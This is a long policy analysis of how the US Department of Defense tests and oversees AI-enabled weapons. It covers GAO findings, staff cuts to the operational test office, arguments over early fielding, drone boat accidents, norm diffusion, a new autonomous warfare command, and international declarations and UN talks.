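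Between June and August 2025, GAO asked ten parts of DoD about one AI project each. Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026) lists them as the Army, Navy, Air Force, Space Force, Marine Corps, three defence agencies, Special Operations Command and Cyber Command. Six respondents had identified risks in using their project in operations, and four had not. Programmes are supposed to look for risks, so the six are not necessarily more worrying than the other four. A project that reports no risks may be at an early stage, or its staff may not have looked hard enough.

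Four respondents told GAO that their project's requirements were not aligned with the tenets. The requirements may conflict with the tenets, or whoever wrote them may just not have had the tenets in mind. Either way, testers normally check a system against its requirements, so they may never check anything the requirements leave out.

Three respondents did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system's output after fielding. This is a serious gap for a learned model, and it is hard to fix if the design leaves no room for recording equipment.

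Some respondents described obstacles that their teams could not remove. The Marine Corps respondent had no access to DoD's Responsible AI tools on classified networks. The Air Force respondent reported that proprietary models came with too little information about their data, algorithms or characteristics, a problem testers face with any closed model.

### What ten answers can show

GAO warned that its results do not describe the whole department. It examined ten of at least 378 projects and did not choose them at random. Even if it had, three uncertain answers about monitoring out of ten would give a 95% confidence interval of about 7% to 65% for the share of all projects with uncertain answers. GAO also took one project from each component, which gives a small agency as much weight as the Army.

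The survey still shows that not all DoD AI projects have a monitoring plan that their own officials know about. But it would be wrong to conclude that 30% of DoD's AI weapons will go unmonitored, especially since some of the ten projects were not weapons.

The survey also cannot show the effects of the January 2026 strategy, because respondents answered at least four months before Secretary Hegseth signed it. The gaps arose under the earlier policy, when DoD still presented the tenets as a priority.

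GAO's findings about the central offices do not depend on the sample. The Responsible AI Working Council, where components are supposed to solve shared problems, did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. Officials from four components told GAO that collaboration would have helped with problems they had during those months. Air Force officials, for example, had trouble getting information about other components' practices while building their own oversight system. The council has resumed meeting but has no charter, so it could easily stop meeting again.

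In 2023, DoD authorised ten posts for its Responsible AI Division, including one for an AI ethicist. Oliverio reported seven vacancies in the division, and officials told GAO that it was unlikely to fill them during its restructuring. The division does not test weapons, but it helps to teach programmes what the guidelines require, and respondents told GAO that more access to such expertise would help them.

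GAO recommended that DoD give the council a charter and act on the staff shortage. DoD agreed to both but had done neither by 22 October 2026, according to Eisner.

### How far the Air Force has come since 2023

The National Academies' *Test and Evaluation Challenges* (2023) provides a baseline for the Air Force. It quotes a national commission on AI, which concluded in 2021 that "an entirely new type of T&E [test and evaluation] will be needed." DoD and the Air Force have since filled some of the gaps the study's committee found.

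| Gap in 2023 | Progress by late 2026 | Still missing |
|---|---|---|
| No settled procedures for testing AI | A binding manual and two guidebooks | Binding methods for reinforcement learning and language models |
| Little experience of testing AI in flight | Flights on the X-62A, converted F-16s and CCA prototypes | Published results from independent operational tests |
| No staff or equipment in operational units to monitor and retrain models | Rules that make programmes plan for changes after fielding | Public evidence that units now have the people and equipment |

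The Department of Defense and the Air Force have made the most progress in written methods and experimental flights. For instance, the Department now recommends continuous testing and certification for particular tasks, which suits a model that changes often. A small expert team can publish a method or fly an experiment, but the Air Force needs many more people to monitor models in every squadron that uses them.

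### Testers who arrive too late

Testers are in short supply, and programmes often involve them after making the main decisions. GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (December 2025) compared DoD's policies with four practices of leading companies. These companies involve testers early, test repeatedly as the product develops, ask users for feedback throughout, and use digital twins (computer models of a product) and digital threads (linked records of its design).

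DoD's policies for software and urgent purchases included parts of these practices. Its policies for major programmes and for the "middle tier", a streamlined route for fielding weapons quickly, largely lacked them. Those two routes account for most of what DoD spends on acquiring weapons.

The review covered all kinds of weapons, but its advice applies strongly to learned models because testers who join after the contract and design are settled may not get the training data or recording equipment they need.

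GAO also questioned the common complaint that testing slows weapons down. DoD expected 79 major programmes to take about 12 years on average to deliver a first capability, compared with 10 years for the 82 programmes GAO had examined in 2019. Programme officials often blame delays on faults that testing uncovers, but GAO traced many of the delays to unrealistic plans made years earlier, including optimistic assumptions about how the weapon would perform in tests. If GAO is right, cutting tests at the end does not remove the cause of the delay, and it leaves users to discover the faults.

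DoD rejected outright only one of GAO's 13 recommendations, which concerned the Navy's test policy, MeriTalk reported. In an August 2026 letter to Hegseth, Senator Elizabeth Warren and other members of Congress wrote that DoD had not yet addressed any of the 13 (Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren, 2026). DoD may have meant to address them in the policy revision it planned for the end of the year.

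In November 2025 Hegseth ordered DoD to modernise its test infrastructure and adopt a more adaptable approach, which fits GAO's advice. The same order called for less test oversight, which departs from that advice. GAO had already sent DoD its draft and did not assess the order.

### The cuts to the operational test office

Congress created the office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation in 1983, after scandals over weapons that had failed in tests or in war. The office approves the services' plans for testing major weapons and judges whether the tests were adequate, but it does not usually run the tests itself. Its reports give Congress a view of a weapon from people who did not build it or ask for the money to buy it.

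On 27 May 2025 Hegseth ordered the office to shrink to 30 civilians, 15 military staff and one senior leader, according to The Washington Times (2025). Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026) reported that the office had 126 civilian posts at the time, 106 of them filled. GAO's June 2026 review, *Weapon Systems Testing*, breaks down the authorised civilian posts by area. It accounts for only 89 of the original posts, but it shows a partial recovery that critics seldom mention.

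| Area | May 2025 | June 2025 | January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Front office | 17 | 7 | 7 |
| Air warfare | 14 | 4 | 6 |
| Naval warfare | 15 | 6 | 8 |
| Space and strategic warfare | 14 | 3 | 9 |
| Land and expeditionary warfare | 19 | 4 | 5 |
| Cyber assessment | 10 | 5 | 9 |
| Unassigned | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 89 | 30 | 45 |

The number of programmes the office oversees also fell, from 265 in fiscal 2024 to 173 in fiscal 2025, because DoD had cancelled or merged some and the office decided that others no longer needed oversight. By GAO's figures, the office had about two programmes per authorised civilian post before the staff cut (265 for 126 posts), nearly six after it (173 for 30), and just under four by January 2026. That ratio understates the loss of expertise, since a specialist in ships cannot easily replace one in electronic warfare.

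Hegseth justified the cuts by writing that an internal review had found "redundant, non-essential, non-statutory functions" that slowed the delivery of weapons. He estimated that the cuts would save more than $300 million a year. GAO agreed that the changes had streamlined some processes. The services also keep their own test organisations, so cutting the director's staff does not directly reduce the number of test flights. But by May 2026, according to the letter from Warren and her colleagues, DoD had given Congress no analysis to justify the cuts.

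The officers who assess individual weapons told GAO that they had been given more programmes, programmes outside their expertise, or both. They thought that troops were now more likely to receive weapons with undocumented shortfalls. These officers have an interest in a larger office, and they were describing a risk rather than counting missed faults. Some of the disruption is documented, however. When the office stopped work on a support contract, its staff had trouble accessing test data for about two months.

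They also feared that the services could use the middle tier to avoid some operational and live fire testing. *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (Scanlon, 2026) reports that the office oversaw only 15 of roughly 110 middle-tier efforts in February 2026. Congress had given it $10.6 million in fiscal 2024 to watch more of them. With so few under oversight, the office has little chance of noticing if a service avoids testing this way. The low share does not prove that any service has done so, because many of these efforts may be small.

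*Cut to DOD's Test Enterprise Alarms Critics, Fearing Loss of 'Honest Broker'*, in Air & Space Forces Magazine, reported a more basic objection from former senior officials when Hegseth announced the cuts. They accepted that weapons might reach troops faster, but feared losing an "honest broker." For AI weapons, the office also sets the rules in Manual 5000.101 and advises the officials who approve autonomous weapons. Six air warfare posts are few to handle that work as well as ordinary aircraft and missiles.

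The public has also lost its main way to see the results. By 31 July 2026 the office had taken all its unclassified annual reports off its website, and Defense News' *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (2026) reported that Warren and Representative Donald Norcross demanded an explanation. DoD's good reasons for keeping some weaknesses secret from enemies hardly apply to old reports that anyone could have copied while they were online.

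Congress has objected to the cuts but has not reversed them. Its defence authorisation act for fiscal 2026 requires the secretary to request enough money each year for the director to carry out the office's legal duties. The requirement also covers fiscal 2027, for which Congress was still negotiating its defence bill in early December. ArcaMax reported that a joint House and Senate spending agreement provided $336 million for test activities including the office, about $18 million more than the White House had requested. Negotiators added a non-binding statement of concern about the staff reductions.

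### Is delay the greater risk?

In the January 2026 strategy, Hegseth claims that delay is riskier than "imperfect alignment" because he expects a long race in military AI. There is a good case for his claim. Troops without a working defence against drones can die while testers wait for a perfect one, and no test range reproduces everything that happens in a war. A new system may also be worth fielding with known faults if the system it replaces is worse.

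But nobody can tell which risk is greater without an estimate of how often the system fails. Suppose an air base has a gun that stops half of the 20 drones that attack each month, and a new model would let it stop 70%. Fielding the model six months early would stop 24 more drones. Over the same six months, 3,000 friendly aircraft pass the base. If the model mistakes one in 1,000 of them for a drone, the gun would fire on about three friendly aircraft. If it mistakes one in 100,000, the expected number is 0.03.

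Early fielding looks reckless at the first error rate but sensible at the second. The base could find out which rate is closer to the truth by running the new model without letting it control the gun. If the model made no mistakes about 3,000 friendly aircraft, the commander could be 95% confident that its error rate was below one in 1,000. The commander could even let the model fire during those months whenever no friendly aircraft were in the air. Either choice would produce evidence sooner than testing at a distant range and be much less dangerous than full use.

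People learn the most from early use when they notice and record failures and can fix the system before many more occur. It helps if each failure does little damage and users have a fallback. A drone that loses its way and lands in a field meets these conditions. A targeting model that mistakes a bus for a missile launcher may not, because the strike can destroy the evidence and there may be no investigation. In that case the model keeps making the error, and DoD has only moved the risk from the test programme to the people near the target, who cannot learn the weapon's limits and adapt to them as troops can.

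The three uncertain answers about monitoring matter to Hegseth's argument because a project that fields a model early and does not monitor it takes the risk without collecting the evidence meant to justify that risk.

The number of systems in the first group also affects how soon a fault is found and how many failures it causes. Suppose a fault causes one failure in 1,000 uses, and each drone flies ten times a month. Ten drones would have about one failure in ten months. A fleet of 500 would have about five a month, so engineers would learn of the fault almost at once, but there would be about five more failures for each month they took to fix it. A small first group is better if a failure could kill someone, though a larger one may be reasonable if the worst result is a lost drone.

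Jack Shanahan, DoD's first AI chief, objected to the race argument before Hegseth's strategy appeared. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Military AI Will Mean Overhauling Test as Well as Tactics*, he warned that if DoD fields systems as fast as possible for fear of losing to China, it will discover in battle that some do not work, and that "the adversary always gets a vote". An enemy who finds a fault first will exploit it. Fielding systems quickly therefore helps only if DoD can also repair its models faster than the enemy can learn to fool them.

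### The drone boats of 2025

Two accidents with the Navy's uncrewed boats illustrate both sides of the argument. In a test off California in July 2025, one boat stalled. While officials tried to fix its software, a second boat hit it, flew over its deck and landed back in the water, Reuters reported the following month. A few weeks earlier, an uncrewed boat suddenly accelerated while a crewed support boat was towing it. The support boat capsized and threw its captain into the water, but the captain survived.

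Reuters attributed the accidents to software failures and human error, including poor communication between the boats' own systems and outside autonomy software. DoD's Defense Innovation Unit, which buys commercial technology for the military, then paused a nearly $20 million contract with L3Harris, one of the software suppliers.

The collision is a reason to hold trials early. It was obvious, people filmed it, and it hurt nobody. It also happened while two companies' boats were operating together, which neither company could have tested alone. In battle, a stalled boat and a collision might have ruined an attack. The Air Force benefited similarly from the crash of its YFQ-42A, which exposed an autopilot fault before any squadron had the aircraft.

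The towing accident is harder to justify as part of learning. Before anyone towed the boat, engineers could probably have tested it for unwanted acceleration while it was tied to a dock or its engine was disconnected. Even when trials start early, inexpensive tests like these should come first because they make the trials safer.

Neither accident is much evidence of how well such boats choose targets. A collision is hard to miss, but a boat that mistook a fishing vessel for a warship at night might leave no witnesses. A programme that relied on accidents to reveal faults could then miss the error.

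### Testing faster without learning less

CNAS's *Safe and Effective* (2025), by Josh Wallin, takes a position between Hegseth and his critics. Wallin accepts that DoD must change how it tests AI, but he looks for savings by cutting duplicated work and finding problems earlier, rather than by gathering less evidence.

Several of his proposals address problems that GAO later found. He wants contracts to require companies to disclose which parts of a system use AI techniques that are hard to assure, so that testers do not encounter "hidden AI". This would help with the Air Force's complaint about proprietary models. He also wants policy offices to work with engineers to turn principles into measures that testers can use. For the vehicle-recognition model, a principle such as minimising unintended bias could become a limit on how much more often the model mislabels civilian trucks in one region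 than in another. If requirements included limits like that, fewer officials would have to answer that their requirements were not aligned with the tenets.

Wallin also proposes that DoD supply common, validated simulators so that each programme does not have to build its own. This could save a lot of time, but a flaw in a shared simulator would affect every programme that relied on it. He also suggests placing operators with developers early and letting testers, operators and programmes revise their measures together as they learn. GAO recommended much the same for weapons in general, which strengthens the case for both suggestions.

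His most direct proposal for speeding up testing is to adapt test safety rules to uncrewed systems, because a crash does not kill a pilot. A programme could then attempt riskier manoeuvres sooner. The towing accident suggests a limit, since people still tow, load, refuel and recover uncrewed craft. Looser rules make sense for flights over an empty range, but not while people are working beside the craft.

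CNAS published these proposals in March 2025, two months before Hegseth cut the operational test office. Most of them would save time later but need more experts at the start to write the measures, validate the simulators and read what companies disclose. DoD could hire these experts or move them from other work, but it cannot save that time if it cuts them first.

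## Which practices are becoming norms, and how do they spread?

Norms are practices that the people who build, buy and fly weapons expect of one another, whether or not a rule requires them. They tend to last longer than practices that depend only on a test office or a directive, because a secretary of defense can shrink the office or rewrite the directive in a day.

### Three marks of a norm

A practice is probably a norm if it is written down, many organisations follow it, and an organisation that departs from it faces legal, commercial or reputational consequences. Pre-flight checklists meet all three criteria. Manuals contain them, almost every crew uses them, and a pilot who ignores one can expect consequences even if the flight ends safely.

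Seven practices in the testing of AI weapons vary widely on the same test:

| Practice | Written down? | Widely practised? | Cost of departing from it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing throughout a system's life | Yes, in Manual 5000.101 and in international texts | Partly. Experimental programmes retest often, but DoD's policies for major weapons largely lack repeated testing | Small |
| Independent operational testing | Yes, in law for major weapons | Yes for major weapons, less clearly on faster buying routes | High for major weapons, because skipping it would break a statute |
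| Separating safety software from mission software | Yes, in an aviation standard and the Air Force's reference architecture | On the Air Force's test jets and its Collaborative Combat Aircraft (CCA) | Commercial. Mission software that does not fit the architecture is hard to sell for the CCA |
| Human authorisation of weapon release | Only for particular weapons, such as the CCA | Usually, though some air defences have automatic modes | Two senior reviews for most autonomous weapons, and political criticism |
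| Monitoring after fielding | Yes, in Directive 3000.09 and Manual 5000.101 | Unclear. Some officials did not know whether anyone would monitor their own project | None visible |
| Incident reporting | For crashes. For wrong targets, mainly in proposals | Crashes become known. Recognition errors may not | Little for recognition errors |
| Access for government testers | Yes, as a duty of programme managers | Patchy, especially for proprietary models | Small, because a vendor that withholds data can still win a contract |

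Independent operational testing of major weapons is the only practice that clearly has all three marks of a norm, and the 2025 staff cuts have made it harder to do well. Separating safety software from mission software is a norm among the smaller group of Air Force units and companies that work on uncrewed jets.

Human authorisation depends more on expectation than on rules. Directive 3000.09 does not require a person to approve each attack, but officials have talked as if it did, and a programme without this step usually faces two senior reviews. The norm can weaken without any change to the rules. For example, pilots' approvals might gradually cover wider areas and longer periods while everyone still called them human authorisation.

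DoD requires programmes to plan for monitoring, but nothing visible happens to those that neglect it. Timing may explain part of this. The Air Force can check whether mission software fits a standard interface before paying for it, but not whether a squadron will still be recording a model's errors three years later, when the people who signed the contract may have moved on. Practices that a buyer can inspect at purchase will probably become norms sooner than those that begin afterwards. This is a reason for some optimism about testers' access to models, because a contract can require it from the start.

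Evidence about what programmes do is limited because much of their work is secret. A classified programme may monitor its models very well, but other programmes can't copy its methods if they can't see them.

### How practices pass between organisations

In 1983 the sociologists Paul DiMaggio and Walter Powell argued that organisations in the same field grow alike, often without becoming more efficient. They gave three reasons for this. Organisations are compelled by those they depend on, they imitate others when they are unsure what to do, and their professionals share the same training. Test practices spread between the services, their contractors and their allies in all three ways.

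DoD can require a practice through directives and contracts. It gave itself 180 days to put its "any lawful use" clause into every AI contract, and it could add a clause on access to training data just as quickly. Congress can in turn impose requirements on DoD. According to Arms Control Today, the rules that a Senate committee approved in July would have included a repository of incidents. Requirements spread a practice quickly, but they can produce compliance only on paper, and a practice that people follow only because of a rule may end when someone waives the rule.

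Auto GCAS, the Air Force's system for preventing crashes into the ground, is spreading to the US Navy and Israel by imitation. The Navy can copy the design, but it can't rely on all of the Air Force's evidence, because carrier pilots fly low towards a ship at every landing. Engineers have to establish again when the system should not intervene.

*U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) quotes Secretary Hegseth as saying that Ukraine's lesson is the need for "a purpose-built system that maximizes the ability to adapt". Ukrainian units learn within days whether a change to a drone helped, because they use it in combat. An American unit in peacetime can copy Ukraine's frequent software updates without finding out whether its own updates are any good, unless someone builds exercises that measure this.

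Norms spread more slowly through professional training. DoD's developmental test office held its first workshop on testing autonomous systems in 2015 and others in 2019 and 2022, according to the Office of the Under Secretary of War for Research and Engineering's *Autonomous Systems*. The test office also sponsors a project that collects lessons from across DoD, NASA, the National Institute of Standards and Technology, companies and universities, and helps individual programmes apply them. The test office planned to publish a guidebook in 2024, but it came out in September 2025, ten years after the first workshop.

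People who run programmes then learn the written methods through courses. In April 2025 DoD's acquisition university (DAU) held a webinar on the guidance and tools for testing AI, described in its *DTE&A’s Guidance and Tools For Test and Evaluation of AI Enabled Systems* (2025). The speakers came from MITRE and the Institute for Defense Analyses, which work for all the services. One of them, Carol Pomales of MITRE, also co-wrote the trustworthiness checklist that DoD's developmental test office received that year. When a few people both develop and teach the methods, the services are likely to learn the same ones and overlook the same problems.

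Checklists spread even more easily than courses. CDAO has published questions for teams to ask themselves, including whether they have tools for continuous monitoring and clear signs for when to retire a model. The test checklist in Tradewind AI's *Overview of RAI Activities Throughout the Product Life Cycle* covers whether the devices in a swarm have been tested together and whether testers have tried human error and deliberate misuse. A team that answers no to all of these questions faces no penalty.

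People also take practices with them when they change jobs. Colonel Valpiani moved from the Air Force Test Pilot School, which flies the X-62A, to a DARPA programme whose F-16s have similar safeguards. He may not have brought the method with him, since the organisations already worked together, but his move fits DiMaggio and Powell's account of how practices spread.

Giving someone the job of spreading good practice would strengthen this route. The National Academies' *Test and Evaluation Challenges in Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems* (2023) recommended that the Air Force designate a general or senior civilian as its champion for AI testing, with relevant expertise, authority and resources. Without authority, the champion could advise programmes to involve testers early but could not require them to.

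### When departures become normal

A practice can also disappear in small steps. The sociologist Diane Vaughan studied the decision to launch the space shuttle Challenger in January 1986, which led to the deaths of all seven people aboard. On earlier flights, hot gas had damaged seals in the booster rockets, which the design was not supposed to allow. Engineers analysed the damage and judged it tolerable, the shuttle flew again, and each safe return made the damage seem more ordinary. NASA formally restricted launches because of the seals, but managers waived the restriction for six flights in a row before the disaster. Vaughan called this the normalisation of deviance. In her account, most of the people involved were following procedures and did not believe they were gambling.

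Waivers of the senior review for autonomous weapons could follow the same pattern. Suppose DoD waives the review for ten weapons, and each has a 5% chance of a serious accident in its first year. If the accidents are independent, the chance of a year with no serious accidents is about 60% (0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60). Officials might then conclude that the reviews had been unnecessary, which would make the next waiver easier to get. But a 5% risk per weapon may be far more than they would have knowingly accepted.

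Outsiders would not see such a run of waivers building up, because DoD does not have to publish them. But there is no public evidence that DoD has waived any review. Vaughan's account is a warning about how the waiver rule could go wrong, and it would be unfair to read it as a description of what DoD has done.

Early fielding fits her account less well. NASA gradually loosened its standard for the seals, whereas Hegseth openly announced a new policy and gave his reasons. Changing a standard is the right response if the old one is too strict. The Air Force also did not treat the YFQ-42A crash as normal, since flights stopped until engineers had corrected the fault.

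Early fielding would turn into the pattern Vaughan described if programmes treated having no reported failures as proof of safety when nobody was looking for failures. As with an assurance case, a programme can guard against this by recording in advance which results would make it withdraw the weapon, and someone outside the programme should hold that record. DoD could apply a similar safeguard to waivers by having each one expire after a year unless an official renews it based on new evidence.

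### One command for uncrewed weapons

Autonomous Warfare Command (AutoWarCom) could spread practices by all three routes at once. Hegseth announced it on 30 September 2026 as a command with "service-like authorities" that would "fuse procurement with operations at scale". He also announced new career fields in each military department for people who will work with autonomous systems.

A temporary team called Project Agincourt is preparing the command. Its leaders are Owen West, who took leave from running the Defense Innovation Unit, and Max Strasiser, a Navy SEAL senior chief, and both report directly to Hegseth. Their memo of 30 November, which Vincent obtained, set these dates:

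- 4 December 2026: send guidance to the joint force, and direct the services on career fields for robotics.
- 31 December 2026: confer with Congress on the command's proposed powers.
- 7 January 2027: send President Trump the nominee for its first permanent commander.
- 1 October 2027: begin initial operations.

Creating a new unified combatant command requires legislation. The memo adds that if Congress does not pass it, the secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary", so some of the plan could still go ahead.

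The services are already reorganising to match. Each will set up a component command, according to *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss ‘generational change’ of Autonomous Warfare Command* (Myers and Tucker, 2026). *US Army to stand up command for unmanned and autonomous warfare* (Scanlon, 2026) reported that a memo dated 1 October, the day after Hegseth's speech, ordered the creation of an Army command for autonomous systems. The new command will replace an existing headquarters, according to *Army converts Futures and Concepts Command to Futures and Autonomy Command* (Myers, 2026).

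A single command could help testing most by letting the services share evidence. Suppose the Army, Navy, Air Force and Marine Corps each test the same recognition model 750 times without a failure. Each service alone can be 95% confident only that the failure rate is below 0.4%, but combining the 3,000 trials lowers that limit to 0.1%. The results can be combined only if all four services tested the same version in similar enough conditions and recorded failures in the same way. Today no one below the secretary's own offices can easily require this, but a joint command with money to spend could.

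The command could also require access to training data in its contracts. A company might refuse such a request from one small programme, but would find it harder to refuse the largest buyer of military drones. Career fields for robotics could include testers who move between services and bring their methods with them. Incident reporting is not yet widespread, but it would become so if every component command had to contribute to a single log of failures.

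It is uncertain whether the command will do any of this. The approved mission in the memo is to "rapidly build and sustain" cheap uncrewed forces at scale "while winning the cost exchange", which means destroying things that cost the enemy more than the weapons cost the United States. A mission statement need not mention testing, but a commander whose success depends on the number and price of drones will feel more pressure to deliver them than to find faults in them.

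Putting procurement and operations under one command also brings the buyer and the user together, which helps operators get what they need. But if the same commander controls the tests, nobody in the chain of command has a reason to report unwelcome results. Independent testers would have to come from outside the command, and the operational test office that could supply them is much smaller than it was. A single command could also spread a poor method. If the Navy now uses a flawed simulator, someone may notice because the Air Force's simulator produces different results, and a shared standard would remove that check.

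The new command needs a law, which Congress could use to require the commander to submit weapons for review under Directive 3000.09 and to keep the command's test organisation separate from its buyers. The directive does not currently name such a command.

### From American principles to international texts

The United States used to lead the effort to spread testing norms abroad. In February 2023 it launched the *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* in The Hague. Vergun's *U.S. Endorses Responsible AI Measures for Global Militaries* presented the declaration as part of a global effort "to build strong norms". Several of the declaration's ten measures closely follow DoD's five ethical principles. They call for auditable methods and data, explicit and well-defined uses, testing throughout the life cycle, and the ability to switch off a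 system that behaves in unintended ways.

Vergun counted 47 endorsing states later that year, and there were 54 by March 2024, when the State Department hosted a plenary meeting of 161 participants from 60 countries. According to Akin Gump's *State Department Hosts Inaugural Plenary Meeting on Responsible Military Use of AI* (2024), the endorsing states planned three working groups, chaired by Austria, Bahrain, Canada, Portugal and the United States. According to TheBlaze's *U.S. to hold a meeting with dozens of allies*, Brazil, China, India, Israel, Russia and Saudi Arabia were missing.

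The Netherlands and South Korea initiated a separate series of summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM). The third summit, held in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, produced *Pathways to Action*. The United States had endorsed the texts of the first two summits but not this one. China, which had supported the first, did not endorse it either. RSIS's *The Uncertain Future of the REAIM Summit* (2026) describes it as the first of the three texts that neither country endorsed.

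| Text | Who joined | Notable absences | Testing duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Political Declaration, 2023 | 54 states by March 2024, including the United States | China, Russia, India, Israel | Rigorous testing within well-defined uses and across the life cycle; checks that updates have not weakened critical safety features; training against automation bias |
| *Pathways to Action*, 2026 | 45 states by July 2026, including Britain, Australia, Japan and Ukraine | United States, China, Russia, India, Israel | Testing in proportion to benefits and risks; a link between each system and the uses it was tested for; updated risk assessments; audit trails and incident reporting |

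None of these duties is legally binding. *Pathways to Action* goes further than the declaration in two ways that matter to testers. It calls for incident reporting and recommends a structured period for troops to become familiar with a system before using it in operations. Its call to tie each system to defined uses is hard to reconcile with a contract that allows "any lawful use".

Support for *Pathways to Action* grew slowly. Of the 85 states at the summit, 35 signed, according to Dawn's *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military*. RSIS counted 40 three weeks later, and the list in REAIM's *A Coruña Declaration* (2026) had reached 45 by July. More than 60 had endorsed the 2024 text. But the 45 include 24 of NATO's 32 members and both of America's partners in the AUKUS defence pact, Australia and Britain. American contractors that sell to these countries may therefore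 face the testing duties as customer requirements, even though the US government has not endorsed them.

RSIS found the lower number concerning and attributed part of the lost momentum to worsening US relations with both China and Europe. CFR's *Military AI Adoption Is Outpacing Global Cooperation* noted that China and the United States sent much smaller delegations than in 2024. The summit's expert commission had recommended a central network of experts to spread knowledge, but *Pathways to Action* left it out. The network may have been the most useful proposal for testing, because it would have given small armed forces the training route that DoD built over ten years.

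The current US position on the Political Declaration is unclear. The Trump administration does not appear to have withdrawn the US endorsement, but it has little need to, because the declaration is not binding. The administration did refuse *Pathways to Action*, which contains very similar testing duties. If it still valued the declaration, it would have had little reason to object to those duties, but it may have objected to other parts of the text or to the summit process as a whole.

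### The UN talks

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under a UN convention on conventional weapons, according to SIPRI, a Stockholm institute that studies armed conflict. Near the end of the talks in September 2026, American and Russian diplomats pushed to delete several safeguards from the draft. NV's *U.S. and Russia remove ethical safeguards from draft U.N. agreement* (2026) attributes this account to the Washington Post, which relied on documents and three people familiar with the talks.

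The deleted passages included requirements that systems be "predictable" and "reliable" and that people review AI-identified targets before a strike. *美俄被曝在联合国管控AI武器谈判中弱化安全条款* (谭, 2026), a report by China's state news agency on the Post's story, adds that the two countries each brought about ten lawyers and made changes so quickly in a closed session that smaller delegations struggled to keep up.

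The deleted words, "predictable" and "reliable", were the part of the draft most closely tied to testing, since a state can show that a weapon has those qualities only by testing it. Presidential Memorandum 11, from June, makes reliability a goal of American policy, but a government can want reliable weapons and still refuse to let other states judge whether it has them. The deletion weakens the norm, because diplomats elsewhere can now cite American objections when they resist the same words.

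The convention's members met again in November but failed to agree on a mandate to negotiate a treaty. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) attributes this to opposition from the United States and Russia, while Stanciuc's *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* (2026) says that Russia blocked formal negotiations. The convention works by consensus, so a single state can block a mandate. The 128 countries will keep talking until 2028. CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that it is still undecided whether any future measures will be binding.

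The UN has also opened a newer forum on military AI in general (Vestner and Cleobury 2026, *AI in the Military Domain*). A General Assembly resolution from the Netherlands and South Korea called for three days of informal exchanges in Geneva in June 2026. The forum covers planning aids and language models as well as weapons, so it might eventually address systems that the talks on autonomous weapons leave out.

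The United States and China have meanwhile dealt with each other directly. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that Trump and President Xi Jinping had agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans (Lawder and Chiacu, 2026, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). The statement adds political support for human authorisation. But "involve" could mean that a pilot approves each shot or that a general approved the campaign a week earlier, and neither country could tell from outside which the other had chosen.

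### Testing with allies and rivals

Allies have a practical reason to agree on test methods because they fight together. If a British drone shares targets with an American one, each air force needs to know what the other's model gets wrong. NATO's revised AI strategy aims to make all AI systems follow, in Lawfare's words, "a verifiable framework of testing, evaluation, verification, and validation". A common framework would let members reuse each other's test results instead of repeating every test, if they share enough data to check the results.

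In April 2023, the AUKUS partners flew drones and drove ground vehicles together at a trial in England. The British defence ministry announced that the teams had retrained models in flight and exchanged models between countries. Both practices complicate testing, because a model retrained in flight is no longer the one that was tested, and a partner who receives a model may have different vehicles, landscapes and rules of engagement.

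Professionals can sometimes agree on methods even when political differences keep their governments from doing so. CNAS (2024) describes a dialogue among experts from the United States, experts from China, and a third group from Europe, Asia, Russia and elsewhere, who explored whether they could agree on principles for testing weapons that rely on AI. A text on the same subject, *AI MILITARY MODEL PRACTICES FOR TEVV* (test, evaluation, verification and validation), recommends collecting test data in conditions as close as possible to operations, filling gaps with synthetic data, and recording where all the data came from. A DoD tester would agree with most of this, since Manual 5000.101 and the guidebooks cover the same topics.

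That agreement is useful because each side is safer if the other's weapons do not attack by mistake, and neither side reveals secrets by adopting a sound way to divide its data. But the experts could not commit their governments to it, and agreeing on a method does not let either side verify that the other uses it.

### Evidence before fielding, or fielding for evidence

Programmes now face conflicting expectations. Congress, GAO and most testers expect them to have evidence before fielding a weapon, while Hegseth and the planners of the new command expect them to field early and get much of their evidence from use.

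Part of the case for requiring evidence first concerns time. Just Security criticised a proposal, made on the opening panel of the summit in Spain, to shorten procurement. It called excessive shortening "both shortsighted and strategically futile", because slow stages exist partly so that engineers can verify a system's technical integrity. This argument is persuasive for stages that include real checks, but less so for the years that GAO blamed on unrealistic plans, because a programme could cut those years without losing any evidence.

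*The DoDs Software Revolution and Its Testing Dilemma* adds that when software determines how forces fight, DoD has to think of many connected programmes as one larger system. It therefore defends independent, comprehensive testing, and it sees both promise and pitfalls in automated tests. But if the system to be tested is a whole network of weapons that change every month, no test before fielding can examine it in its final form, and some of the evidence will have to come from use.

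Early fielding is starting to look like a norm. Hegseth's January memorandum put the expectation in writing, and the Air Force acted on it when it ordered the CCA before either type had fired a missile. An office that insists on more tests may be listed among the "blockers" that the memorandum directs DoD to remove. Fielding on thin evidence has probably also become less risky for an office, because fewer independent testers are left to point it out.

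Programmes can meet both expectations if they field early only where a failure would do little harm. But early fielding relies on monitoring and incident reporting, which are among the weakest of the seven practices. No programme is publicly known to have lost funding or approval for failing to record its model's errors.
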